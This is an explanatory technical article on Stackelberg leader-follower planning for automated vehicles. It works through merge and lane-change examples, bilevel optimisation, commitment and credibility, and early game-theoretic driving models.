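# Stackelberg planning for automated vehicles: leading drivers who react, and solving the resulting bilevel problem

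## Why a car that expects others to react faces a two-level problem

Stackelberg planning is a way of choosing an automated car's path on the assumption that nearby drivers will react to it. A leader commits to a plan, and a follower sees the plan and responds in whatever way suits the follower best. The leader can work out that response beforehand and chooses its plan accordingly. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg used this model to analyse competing firms in 1934. In driving, the automated car is the leader and a human driver is the follower. Researchers have applied the model to merging, lane changes, overtaking and junctions without traffic lights.

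When an automated car, which planning researchers call the ego vehicle, nears the end of a slip road, it needs a gap in the main lane. The driver just behind that gap may brake and widen it, or hold speed and let it close. The driver's choice depends partly on how the ego vehicle moves over the next few seconds, and the ego vehicle's best move depends on what the driver does. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call on-ramp merging a classic setting for two-player models. The ramp is short, so the car must decide quickly, and it often faces a single driver who may or may not yield.

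A planner is the part of the car's software that chooses its trajectory, which is its position, heading and speed at each instant over the next few seconds. A model of the car's dynamics computes each trajectory from a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and the planner looks for the trajectory with the lowest value of a cost function. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) sent one-tenth-scale cars through a junction using a cost with three terms: the squared departure from a desired speed, the squared acceleration, and a penalty that grows as the predicted distance between the two cars shrinks below a safety distance. Because the penalty depends on both cars, the ego vehicle (the one being planned for) cannot compute its own cost without a trajectory for the other car.

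The car plans only a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step, discards the rest and plans again from its new position. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control. Kataria and colleagues plan 1.5 seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, gives two reasons for the short horizon: it keeps the computation manageable, and sensors have limited range. Replanning also helps the car recover from wrong predictions, because each new plan starts from what the driver has actually done. It does not change the assumptions about the driver used within each round.

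### Planning around a forecast

Planners usually handle the driver's half of the problem with predict-then-plan, which forecasts the other car's path first and then plans around it as if nothing the ego vehicle did could change it. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (September 2026), in *INTERACT*, still described this as the predominant order in driving software that separates prediction from planning. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, call it the "pipeline" approach, in which other cars reach the planner as "unalterable moving obstacles". In the merge, the driver has been holding a steady speed, so the forecast has the driver continue at that speed. The predicted gap stays too short, and the ego vehicle waits, and may still be waiting when the slip road ends.

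Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named this failure the "freezing robot" problem while working on robots that move through crowds of pedestrians. Driving papers mostly write "frozen robot". Once the surroundings get complicated enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that better models of individual pedestrians, which much of the early work pursued, could not solve the problem in general. Even if a robot knows exactly where every pedestrian will walk, it treats those paths as fixed. Each extra person then takes up more of the limited floor, so the best remaining route gets worse as the crowd grows. Uncertainty about the paths makes each person take up still more floor. The problem also arises outside dense crowds. A few people walking shoulder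 to shoulder will send a robot with perfect forecasts all the way round them, although they would have parted to let it through. People get across crowded rooms because everyone adjusts to everyone else. In 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall, Trautman found that a planner without any model of this mutual adjustment behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that had one.

For cars, the evidence depends on the situation. Distelzweig and colleagues ran their planner twice with the same forecasting model, once with forecasts that depended on the ego vehicle's intended manoeuvre and once with forecasts that ignored it. Over 30 simulated lane-change scenarios, ignoring the manoeuvre lowered the score by 4.36 points from 89.07 out of 100. The car made less progress along its route but was no less safe, as one would expect of a planner that waits too much. On a wider set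 of difficult scenarios, the two versions scored practically the same. In the lane changes, the learned forecast that ignored the ego vehicle also did no better than the crude assumption that every car keeps its present velocity, which lowered the score by 3.79 points. With so few scenarios, the difference between those two losses means little, but it gives no sign that more accurate forecasting would have helped.

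*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in simulated merges into an occupied lane, where drivers varied in their willingness to yield. Predict-then-plan completed 37.5% of the merges. Three planners whose forecasts took the ego vehicle's plan into account completed between 56% and 62.5%, and the paper's own method, which also probes whether a driver is cooperative, completed 75%. All five used the same forecasting model and planning algorithm, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the two are linked fairly well. In a second scenario, an on-ramp, however, the three intermediate planners collided in 15% to 25% of runs, compared with 10% for predict-then-plan, because they overestimated other drivers' readiness to give way. Trautman had warned that a robot that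 expects the whole crowd to step aside becomes overaggressive and possibly dangerous.

### Best responses and two kinds of equilibrium

To include the driver's reaction in the plan, the planner needs a rule for predicting it. Game theory offers a simple one, in which the driver also has a cost function and acts to keep it low. Researchers estimate this function from recorded driving. A player's best response is the choice that minimises that player's cost, given the other player's choice.

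In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can do better by changing course alone. This suits players who choose at the same moment. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses first, picking the plan that works out best given that the follower will best-respond to it, and the follower then makes that response. The leader's plan is generally not a best response to the follower's choice, and the whole advantage of leading comes from this.

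Having one car choose first can settle things that simultaneous choice leaves open. When Kataria and colleagues simulated two identical cars starting from rest at a junction, the Nash controller made both yield, which avoided a collision but didn't settle who should go first. With one car assigned to lead, the leader went and the follower gave way. A leader still yielded when the predicted collision penalty outweighed the other terms in its objective.

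In predict-then-plan, the human can be seen as the leader, because the driver's path comes first and the ego vehicle adapts to it. *Driving is a Game* (2025) sorts planners into human-leader, robot-leader, joint and co-leader methods. Joint methods optimise everyone's motion together, and co-leader methods let influence run both ways. Fisac and colleagues describe Stackelberg planning as inverting the roles in predict-then-plan. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), the bias inverts too, with more aggressive driving when forecasts depend on the ego vehicle's plan and more passive driving when they ignore it.

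### The driver's problem inside the car's problem

Write a for the ego vehicle's plan, h for the driver's, and J_E and J_H for their costs. The leader's problem is then:

minimise J_E(a, h*(a)) over a,

where h*(a) minimises J_H(a, h) over h.

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that has the solution of another one among its constraints. At the upper level, the ego vehicle chooses a to optimise J_E. At the lower level, the driver takes a as given and chooses h to optimise J_H. The ego vehicle can influence h only through its choice of a. If several responses are equally good for the driver, h*(a) is a set and the model needs a tie-break. Kataria and colleagues use the common convention that the follower picks whichever of these responses is best for the leader, which is an optimistic assumption in traffic. The same two levels appear at the scale of whole traffic streams in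 *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), where automated vehicles make up the upper level and human drivers respond at the lower level by choosing lanes at a bottleneck.

Sadigh arrived at this structure by simplifying a full game in which the car and driver each try to influence the other and neither knows what the other is after. Sadigh abandoned the full game on the grounds that no known method could solve it with continuous motions and that people do not compute equilibria in everyday tasks. The simplified version assumes that the driver treats the car's plan over the next moments as settled and responds as well as possible. Sadigh argues that this is reasonable because the horizon is short enough for a driver to extrapolate what the car is about to do. The thesis maximises rewards and this account minimises costs, but a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

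The nested problem takes a lot of computation to solve. To evaluate a single candidate a, the planner must first solve the driver's problem for that a. No formula for h*(a) exists for realistic cars, so the planner has to solve the lower problem numerically for each candidate. Constraints, such as limits on acceleration or a minimum distance, make the problem difficult to solve in real time, as *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) points out for overtaking.

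### The merge in numbers

A version small enough to solve by hand has only one decision for each player. Let a be the ego vehicle's change of speed and h the driver's, in metres per second, with negative numbers for braking. A difference a − h of 2 opens the gap that both want (the driver would also prefer not to have another car's bumper just ahead). Each player dislikes changing speed, and each dislikes falling short of the gap:

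J_E = a² + (a − h − 2)²

J_H = h² + (a − h − 2)²

The driver's best response to a fixed a is found by setting the derivative of J_H with respect to h to zero, which gives 2h − 2(a − h − 2) = 0, or h*(a) = (a − 2)/2. If the ego vehicle does nothing (a = 0), the driver brakes by 1. Each unit the ego vehicle adds to its speed reduces the driver's braking by half a unit.

A predict-then-plan car forecasts h = 0 from the driver's steady motion. It minimises a² + (a − 2)² and chooses a = 1, with a predicted cost of 2. The driver instead reacts by −0.5, which lowers the car's cost to 1.25 and gives the driver a cost of 0.50. Here the forecast error only makes the car do more than it needed to. But if the car can add at most 1 and merging requires a difference of at least 1.5 between a and h, no permitted plan achieves the merge under the forecast h = 0. The car freezes, although choosing a = 1 would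 have led the driver to react by −0.5 and produced the required difference.

In a Nash equilibrium, each choice is a best response to the other. The ego vehicle's best response to h is (h + 2)/2, and combining this with the driver's rule gives a = 2/3 and h = −2/3, at a cost of 0.89 each. A predict-then-plan car that keeps correcting its forecast converges to this point. If it takes the observed −0.5 as its next forecast, it picks 0.75, the driver responds with −0.625, and the car then picks 0.69. The car does not move beyond the equilibrium because it treats the driver's latest choice as fixed in every round.

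The Stackelberg leader substitutes h*(a) into its own cost before minimising. The shortfall a − h − 2 becomes a/2 − 1, so the leader minimises a² + (a/2 − 1)². Setting the derivative 2a + (a/2 − 1) to zero gives a = 0.4, and the driver responds with h = −0.8.

| Planner | Ego change a | Driver change h | Speed difference | Ego cost | Driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
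| Nash | 2/3 | −2/3 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Stackelberg | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.28 |

The leader gains by doing less and making the driver brake more. Calculus shows where the gain comes from. When a changes, the leader's cost changes directly and also through the driver's answer:

dJ_E/da = ∂J_E/∂a + (∂J_E/∂h)(dh*/da)

The second part is the influence term. At the Nash point the direct part is zero, so a planner that uses only the direct part stops there. The influence term at that point is (4/3)(1/2) = 2/3. It is positive, so the leader can lower its cost by easing off, since the driver makes up half of whatever the leader leaves undone. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (2026) states the general condition that the total derivative is zero at the leader's optimum, though the direct part need not be.

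Compared with the Nash outcome, leading lowers the ego vehicle's cost by 0.09 and raises the driver's by 0.39, and it produces a smaller gap than either of the other planners. A joint method, which minimises the sum of the two costs, would choose a = 0.8 and h = −0.8, giving each player a cost of 0.80. That is the same as the ego vehicle's cost when it leads, and far lower than the driver's. But the driver's best response to a = 0.8 is h = −0.6, which would raise the ego vehicle's cost to 1.00. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) raises the same doubt about joint methods in real traffic, where drivers may not share the objective that the method assigns to them.

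The leader does less here because, in these two cost functions, one car's effort replaces the other's. With some other cost functions, the influence term has the opposite sign and the leader does best by being more assertive, as when the car in Sadigh's simulator moved in front of a driver to slow the driver down. Either way, the leader's saving lasts only as long as the driver believes the leader will stick to its plan.

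## What committing first gains, and when it fails: theory from 1934

The leader-follower model began with firms choosing how much to produce. Von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), the English translation of a 1934 German book, took up a problem that the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot posed in 1838. Two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as their joint output rises. Cournot assumed that each firm treats the other's output as fixed, much as a predict-then-plan car treats other traffic. Stackelberg called this the dependent position. In the independent position, a firm knows that its rival will adapt and chooses its output accordingly.

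Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm that takes its rival's output q as given does best to produce (12 − q)/2. If both firms do this, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm takes the independent position, it produces 6, the other cuts back to 3, and they earn 18 and 9. If both take the independent position, each produces 6 and the price falls to zero. Stackelberg saw no way to predict which position a firm would take, and concluded that such markets have no equilibrium. Later economists mostly set that conclusion aside and kept the case with one firm in each position.

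In this market, leading also helps the customers, who get 9 units at a price of 3 instead of 8 at a price of 4. Cinar and Laine (2024), in *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, cite earlier findings that total welfare is generally higher in Stackelberg duopolies than in Cournot duopolies, and ask whether something similar holds between racing cars. It doesn't hold in the merge worked through earlier, where there are no customers to benefit and leading raises the two cars' combined cost from 1.78 to 2.08.

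### Why the leader does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium

The proof is short. Let (a_N, h_N) be a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and suppose the driver has exactly one best response to every plan. Since h_N is a best response to a_N, it must be the only one, so h*(a_N) = h_N. The leader is free to choose a_N, and its lowest attainable cost therefore satisfies:

min over a of J_E(a, h*(a)) ≤ J_E(a_N, h*(a_N)) = J_E(a_N, h_N).

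This covers every equilibrium of that kind, including the leader's favourite. It doesn't protect the driver or show that leading is better than following. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, points out that a potential leader may prefer to follow. That player could give the other enough information to lead, but the other might decline.

The restriction to players who do not randomise matters. A goalkeeper who must pick a side before the penalty taker shoots will let in nearly every shot, but one who dives at random at the last moment guesses right about half the time. The leader's guarantee returns if the leader can commit to probabilities as well as to single actions. For two-player games of this kind, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, "as a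 set", at least as high as its payoffs in Nash equilibria and in correlated equilibria, where a shared signal such as a traffic light tells each player what to do. TheLEADER's payoffs are compared as a set because ties can leave it with more than one equilibrium payoff.

Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. One possible reason, based on the proof above, is that two followers react to each other as well as to the leader. Even if the leader plays its part in a Nash equilibrium, the followers may settle on a different pair of responses from the pair in that equilibrium.

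Ties can also break the guarantee when there is only one follower. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to merge, and the driver is indifferent between changing lane and braking to make room. The ego vehicle's payoff from merging is 2 if the driver changes lane, but 1 if the driver brakes, because the driver ends up close behind. Waiting for another gap gives 1.5. Under the optimistic rule, the driver breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the ego vehicle merges and expects 2. Under the pessimistic rule, the driver breaks ties against the leader, so the ego vehicle waits and gets 1.5. But merging while the driver changes lane is a Nash equilibrium with a payoff of 2, so a pessimistic leader can get less than a Nash payoff, which cannot happen under the optimistic rule.

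A planner can adopt the optimistic rule without mentioning ties. Cinar and Laine have the leader minimise its cost over both cars' trajectories, provided the other car's trajectory is optimal for that car. If several are optimal, the minimisation picks the one that is best for the leader. Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) assume the worst case instead in *Who Plays First?*, which plans for groups of robots. Exact ties must be rare on a road, but near-ties are probably common, and in a near-tie a small error in the driver's estimated cost function can make the planner predict the wrong response. The pessimistic figure therefore seems more useful for a car.

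### A merge with two choices each

Each player can either go or yield. The first number in each cell is the ego vehicle's payoff and the second is the driver's, and higher is better.

| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| Ego vehicle yields | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

The players crash if both go and waste time if both yield. Without randomising, the game has two Nash equilibria, one for each order of passing, and the payoffs favour neither. In a third equilibrium, each player goes with probability 3/13. They then crash about 5% of the time and both yield about 59% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of −0.77.

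A leader can choose among these. If the ego vehicle commits to going, the driver's best response is to yield, and the ego vehicle gets 2. If it commits to yielding, the driver goes and the ego vehicle gets 0, so it commits to going.

Here, going is already the best response to a driver who yields, so commitment only settles which equilibrium the players reach. In the merge with continuous speeds, the leader gained by committing to 0.4, which was not a best response to the driver's −0.8. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows more generally that in two-player games with finitely many actions, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium, except in degenerate cases with ties.

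The reason is that a leader with a better reply to the follower's response could commit to playing that reply with a tiny probability. A change that small wouldn't alter the follower's response, and the leader would gain, so the original commitment can't have been the best one. This argument fails with continuous speeds, because even a small change in a shifts h.

So far the driver has always yielded. If the driver fails to yield with probability p, going has an expected value of 2(1 − p) − 10p, or 2 − 12p. The ego vehicle gets 0 by letting the driver through, so going is better only when p is below 1/6.

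A payoff of −10 for a crash is very mild when a successful merge is worth 2. If the crash payoff is −1,000, going is worth 2 − 1,002p, and the limit on p drops to about 0.002, or one driver in 500. Even this treats a crash as no worse than 500 smooth merges are good, which few people would accept. As a rule of thumb, p has to stay below the gain from going first divided by the loss from a crash. A more severe crash also gives an attentive driver more reason to yield, so p should fall somewhat, though not for a driver who hasn't noticed the car.

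### Making the follower believe it

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, worked out what it takes to commit. He published the idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), whose central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling traces the idea to graduate school and to reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, though not the book itself.

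Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Insisting on the lower price achieves little if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, the buyer would walk away from a higher price. The seller can then only take the offer or leave it. The bet must be irrevocable and the seller must know about it, or the buyer gives up flexibility without gaining anything.

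Schelling also describes a game with the same structure as the two-choice merge. Whoever commits first wins, and if both players commit at once, the result is a stalemate, or a collision in the case of a merge. Simultaneous commitments are more likely when messages are delayed. If the players bargain by letter, for example, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. A player known to be out of reach then has an advantage, because no message can deter that player. Similarly, a driver visibly looking at a phone unintentionally takes the lead at a merge, and the ego vehicle does best to wait.

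### A plan the leader wants to break

Announcing a plan does not commit the ego vehicle to it. In the merge with continuous speeds, its cost is J_E = a² + (a − h − 2)². As leader, it plans a = 0.4 and the driver brakes by 0.8. If the driver brakes first, h is fixed at −0.8 when the ego vehicle acts, and the vehicle's cost becomes a² + (a − 1.2)², which is lowest at a = 0.6. Switching to this value lowers its cost from 0.80 to 0.72. The driver's cost also falls, from 1.28 to 1.00, so neither has reason to object at that point.

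The ego vehicle loses its advantage if the driver knows that it will meet any h with its own best response, (h + 2)/2. The driver can then put that rule into J_H, just as the leader put h*(a) into J_E. The driver brakes by only 0.4 and the ego vehicle has to add 0.8, which swaps their costs to 1.28 for the ego vehicle and 0.80 for the driver. The ego vehicle has become the follower because it acted last and nothing held it to its plan. If the two act at the same moment and the driver discounts the plan, they end up at the Nash equilibrium, with a cost of 0.89 each.

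Some drivers don't react to the plan. If h stays at 0 and the ego vehicle keeps to a = 0.4, its cost is 2.72. The vehicle does little because its plan assumes the driver will do the rest. A predict-then-plan car would have chosen a = 1, for a cost of 2.

| Situation | Ego change a | Driver change h | Ego cost | Driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver believes the plan, leader keeps it | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
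| Driver believes the plan, leader revises it | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Driver acts first and expects the revision | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Driver ignores the plan, leader keeps it | 0.4 | 0 | 2.72 | 2.56 |

Control engineers met the same difficulty in the early 1970s. Basar and Olsder (1980) credit Chen and Cruz in 1972, and Simaan and Cruz in 1973, with bringing Stackelberg's model into control theory. The 1973 work includes *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*. These researchers applied the model to dynamic games, in which the players' actions change the state of a system over time. For two cars, the state is their positions, headings and speeds. Basar and Olsder describe the leader as the player with enough power to enforce a strategy on the other, and a car on a slip road may not have that power.

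An open-loop strategy fixes the whole sequence of actions at the start. A feedback strategy sets each action based on the state at that moment. Hu and colleagues write an open-loop strategy as u_t = γ_t(x_0) and a feedback strategy as u_t = γ_t(x_t), where u_t is the action at time t, x is the state and γ is the strategy.

Ordinary optimal plans satisfy the principle of optimality, which means that if a player stops halfway and solves the remaining problem afresh, the answer is the rest of the original plan. The follower's plan has this property as long as the leader sticks to its plan, because the follower then faces an ordinary minimisation. The leader's plan generally lacks this property, as Simaan and Cruz showed in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (1973).

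In the merge, for example, the influence term drops out of the ego vehicle's gradient once the driver has braked, so the vehicle no longer has a reason to hold a down to 0.4. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Similarly, a government that promises low taxes to attract factories is tempted to raise taxes once the factories are built. Cruz also uses a government and the private sector as an example of a leader and a follower.

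Simaan and Cruz's remedy was the feedback Stackelberg solution, which works backwards from the end. At the last step, it solves a one-step leader-follower game for every state the players might be in, and records what each player would pay from there. At the step before, each player's cost is:

J_k = L(x_k, a_k, h_k) + V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}),

where L is that player's cost for the present step and V_{k+1} is the recorded cost of the state the step leads to. The method solves another one-step game with these costs, and repeats this back to the start. The leader still chooses first within each step, but it can't rely on a promise about later steps that it wouldn't want to keep when the time came. When the driver brakes first, the method gives a = 0.8 and h = −0.4, the third row of the table. Cruz notes that this solution is easier to compute than the fully committed one, though harder than a Nash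 equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues later built a dynamic program of this kind for driving.

Basing a rule on the current state does not make it credible. For example, a leader could announce that it will merge even in states where the driver refuses to brake, but following that rule could cause a crash that the leader would rather avoid. Schelling lists the threat to bump a car that doesn't yield among threats that nobody has any incentive to carry out. Working backwards rules out this threat, because the leader would prefer to brake when the time came to carry it out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005) credits the German economist Reinhard Selten with later formalising Schelling's ideas about credible threats. Selten required a strategy to be optimal from every point at which a player might have to carry it out.

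Receding-horizon planning falls between the open-loop and feedback solutions. A planner like Sadigh's computes an open-loop plan for the leader in each round, but the car follows only the first step. Cruz noted in 1975 that if the leader may revise its strategy at set times, only the first interval of each plan may ever take effect, and the strategies may fluctuate. Kataria and colleagues' small cars plan fifteen steps at a time, and fourteen of them remain open to revision.

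How much harm this does depends on what drivers respond to. They see only the steps the car takes, not its plan. If they extrapolate from those steps, as Sadigh assumed, a car that keeps beginning a leader's plan may keep getting the response the plan relies on. If they have learned how such cars behave after someone brakes for them or fails to, they will respond to that instead, and part of the leader's computed advantage won't be real.

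### What can hold a car to its plan

A car is physically committed to its planned motion only briefly. If it changes its planned acceleration by 3 metres per second squared, then after a tenth of a second its speed differs from the plan by 0.3 metres per second and its position by 1.5 centimetres. After a second and a half, the differences are 4.5 metres per second and more than 3 metres, which can easily determine who goes first.

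A slow vehicle can be better placed to lead than a fast one. Suppose a loaded lorry cannot add more than 0.4 to its speed. The driver in the main lane knows this and brakes by 0.8. The lorry gets the leader's cost of 0.80 without announcing anything, whichever of them acts first. Schelling wrote of bargaining that "weakness is often strength". If the limit is 0.5 instead, the driver brakes by 0.75 and the lorry's cost is 0.81, still below the Nash cost of 0.89.

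*The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders that, like the lorry, commit to a range of actions but remain free to choose within it. If the available ranges divide the leader's options into adjoining intervals, the leader's payoff lies between its Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs. With other sets of ranges, the leader can do worse than in any Cournot outcome, so partial commitment isn't always better than none.

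Momentum can bind a car more tightly. Schelling's example is a driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible, so that another driver who realises this has to yield. Schelling connects this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one person may still be able to prevent an accident after the other no longer can. The committed driver leaves that last chance to the other. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop, so once it is closer than that to the merge point, it cannot stop before reaching it. If the driver in the main lane has misjudged the situation, the ego vehicle can no longer avoid a collision by stopping. An automated car's safety depends largely on its ability to brake late, but that ability also makes its commitment hard for other drivers to believe.

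Position is easier for the other driver to see. In Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, pedestrians cross against the lights and deter trucks by walking in front of them. A car does something similar when it edges its front corner over the lane marking, and at low speed it can move in stages small enough to reverse. Schelling observed that a sequence of actions can make a commitment firmer. This kind of commitment seems the most practical for a merging car, because the other driver gets several chances to show whether they are likely to yield before a mistake becomes serious.

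Engineers could also fix the car's policy in advance. Schelling describes bargaining through an agent whose instructions are difficult to change and visible to the other side. A rule such as "add no more than 0.4 when merging" could serve as those instructions, provided the planner can't override it on the road, even when 0.6 becomes the better choice after the driver has braked. Drivers can't inspect the software, so they would have to learn the rule from how the cars behave.

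That means building a reputation. Schelling argued that the advantage goes to a party who can point to many other negotiations that a concession here would damage. A large fleet running the same software is in that position, and an individual driver usually isn't. But a reputation forms only if other drivers learn how the fleet behaves, and few people see any given merge. Drivers would also have to recognise the fleet's cars. They might instead learn that these cars always brake when challenged, and in the two-choice game they would then go every time and leave the ego vehicle with a payoff of 0.

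Schelling also offered a half-serious solution to the right-of-way problem. The first driver to become fully and visibly insured wins, since that driver no longer has a reason to avoid an accident and no company will then insure the other. An automated car with a heavy collision penalty in its cost function has nearly the opposite incentive. It also can't pay the other driver to yield. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) considers leaders who can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome, but drivers have no custom of paying for right of way, which Schelling thought made deadlocks on narrow roads worse.

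Commitment is much easier when the vehicles can communicate and someone has the authority to rank them. In Hu and colleagues' air-traffic example, a controller decides the order in which aircraft commit and broadcasts it, and each aircraft then sends its planned path to those lower in the order. Their scaled-down delivery trucks do the same by radio. Cinar and Laine call the labels leader and follower "baseless" when players do not coordinate their roles. A human driver receives no broadcast and has to judge from the ego vehicle's motion whether it plans to lead, and the driver may plan to lead too.

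## Choosing among a few manoeuvres: driving games solved by enumeration, from 1999

The first driving games gave each driver only a couple of options. Earlier merging models covered how through traffic affects the merging car but not the reverse, although drivers in the lane beside a slip road often move over to let someone in. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, therefore modelled the two drivers together and applied the model to videotaped merges. The merging driver either merges or stays on the slip road, and the through driver either gives way or doesn't. Each driver predicts what the other will do and chooses the action that is best for themselves, so neither leads.

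Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, object to Kita's assumptions that drivers instantly know everything that has happened so far and that both cars hold a constant speed during the merge. With constant speeds, the model cannot predict whether the other driver will brake, which is what a merging planner most needs to predict. In their own game, the drivers also choose simultaneously. The merging driver can merge, wait to be overtaken, or overtake and use the gap ahead, while the driver in the main lane yields or blocks. The model correctly predicted about 86% of decisions in recorded merges. They also note that drivers rarely compete over a merge, so a model can get many of these decisions right simply by expecting cooperation.

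### Making the deciding driver a leader

Yoo (2012), working with Reza Langari at Texas A&M University, modelled highway driving as a Stackelberg game with three players, and a merging version followed in 2013. Yoo and Langari (2020) describe the highway game more fully in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*. They argue that a lane change has a natural order, in which one driver considers moving over, works out what the others would do, and acts, after which the others make room or close the gap.

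The leader is the driver considering a lane change, and the followers are the nearest drivers behind in the lanes on either side. Each of the three drivers can go left, go straight or go right, which gives 27 combinations of actions. One follower chooses before the other and anticipates the other's response, so the problem has three nested levels.

Payoffs are in metres. A driver gets the distance to the car ahead, up to a limit on how far the driver looks, and a lane change adds a safety margin:

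margin = gap to the car behind in the new lane − closing speed × look-ahead time − room needed to change lane.

An aggressiveness index q runs from 0 (fully cautious) to 1 (fully aggressive or inattentive), with 0.5 as normal. A higher q shortens the driver's look-ahead time. Suppose the gap is 30 metres, the car behind is closing at 8 metres per second and the lane change needs 10 metres. A driver who looks one second ahead sees a margin of 12 metres, and one who looks three seconds ahead sees a margin of −4 metres. Aggressive drivers also accelerate and steer harder, and they are slower to notice a car entering their lane.

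Adding the two parts makes a metre of open road worth as much as a metre of safety margin. If the cautious driver in this example has 20 metres ahead in the present lane and 50 in the new one, staying scores 20 and changing lane scores 46, so the driver changes lane despite the negative safety margin. A payoff for real cars would need to penalise a negative margin much more steeply.

Yoo and Langari tested pairs of drivers with one car 50 metres behind the other and travelling 30% faster. Two normal drivers both changed lane, two aggressive drivers did so sooner and came dangerously close, and two cautious drivers stayed in their lanes. In a simulation of a 200-metre stretch of three-lane highway, attentive drivers had 1 crash and 12 near-crashes, while drivers with q at 0.75 had 2 crashes and 26 near-crashes. This increase agrees in direction with a US study that recorded 100 cars for over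 a year, but the model's crash rates were too high throughout, and Yoo and Langari describe the comparison as qualitative. More close calls would be expected anyway, because q shortens the look-ahead time by design.

*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) describes a game in which the merging driver leads and a driver in the main lane follows. The merging driver can move left into traffic or stay on the slip road, and the other driver can move left or go straight. The penalty for staying grows as the slip road runs out. If merging at once is not the best choice, the merging driver plays the same game with predicted positions to see whether speeding up or slowing down would open a different gap.

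In one scenario, with the merging car at 70 kilometres per hour and traffic at 80, normal and aggressive drivers merged ahead of the nearest competing car, while a cautious driver slowed down and merged behind the next one. The main-lane cars in these runs kept to preset speeds, so they did not respond to the leader. In further runs, the main-lane car played its own game. When its driver was very cautious, a normal merging driver disturbed traffic less than a very cautious or very aggressive one.

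Every driver in the highway model leads their own game and keeps their payoffs private. Yoo and Langari acknowledge that followers therefore may not make the best responses a leader predicts. They consider this realistic, and it probably is, but it means two drivers can each expect the other to give way.

### Checking every pair

Games this small can be solved by enumeration, which means checking every combination. For a two-player game the procedure has four steps:

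1. Take one of the leader's actions and simulate it with every action open to the follower.
2. Keep the response with the lowest cost to the follower.
3. Record what the leader would pay with that response.
4. Repeat for the leader's other actions, and choose the one with the lowest recorded cost.

Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example in which the ego vehicle, stuck behind a slow bus, can change lane or stay, and a car in the next lane can accelerate or brake. Each cell gives the ego vehicle's cost, then the other driver's, and lower is better.

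| | Other driver accelerates | Other driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle changes lane | 1, 6 | 3, 4 |
| Ego vehicle stays | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |

If the ego vehicle changes lane, the other driver prefers braking, at a cost of 4 instead of 6, and the ego vehicle's cost is 3. If the ego vehicle stays behind the bus, the other driver prefers accelerating, and the ego vehicle's cost is 2. The ego vehicle, as leader, therefore stays behind the bus.

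In the Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the ego vehicle changes lane and the other driver brakes, at costs of 3 and 4. Both players do better here when the ego vehicle leads, but only if it sticks to the manoeuvre it committed to. Once the other driver has accelerated, changing lane would lower the ego vehicle's cost from 2 to 1 and raise the other driver's from 3 to 6. The numbers are illustrative, and it is odd that changing lane has the lowest cost for the ego vehicle when the other driver accelerates.

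Enumeration solves the two-level problem exactly for the listed actions, because it evaluates the leader's objective for every one of them after computing the follower's response. It therefore cannot get stuck in a local optimum. It also needs no derivatives, so the objective can jump when cars collide, and the simulator can be as complicated as the available time allows. To impose a speed limit or a minimum distance, the planner deletes the combinations that violate it.

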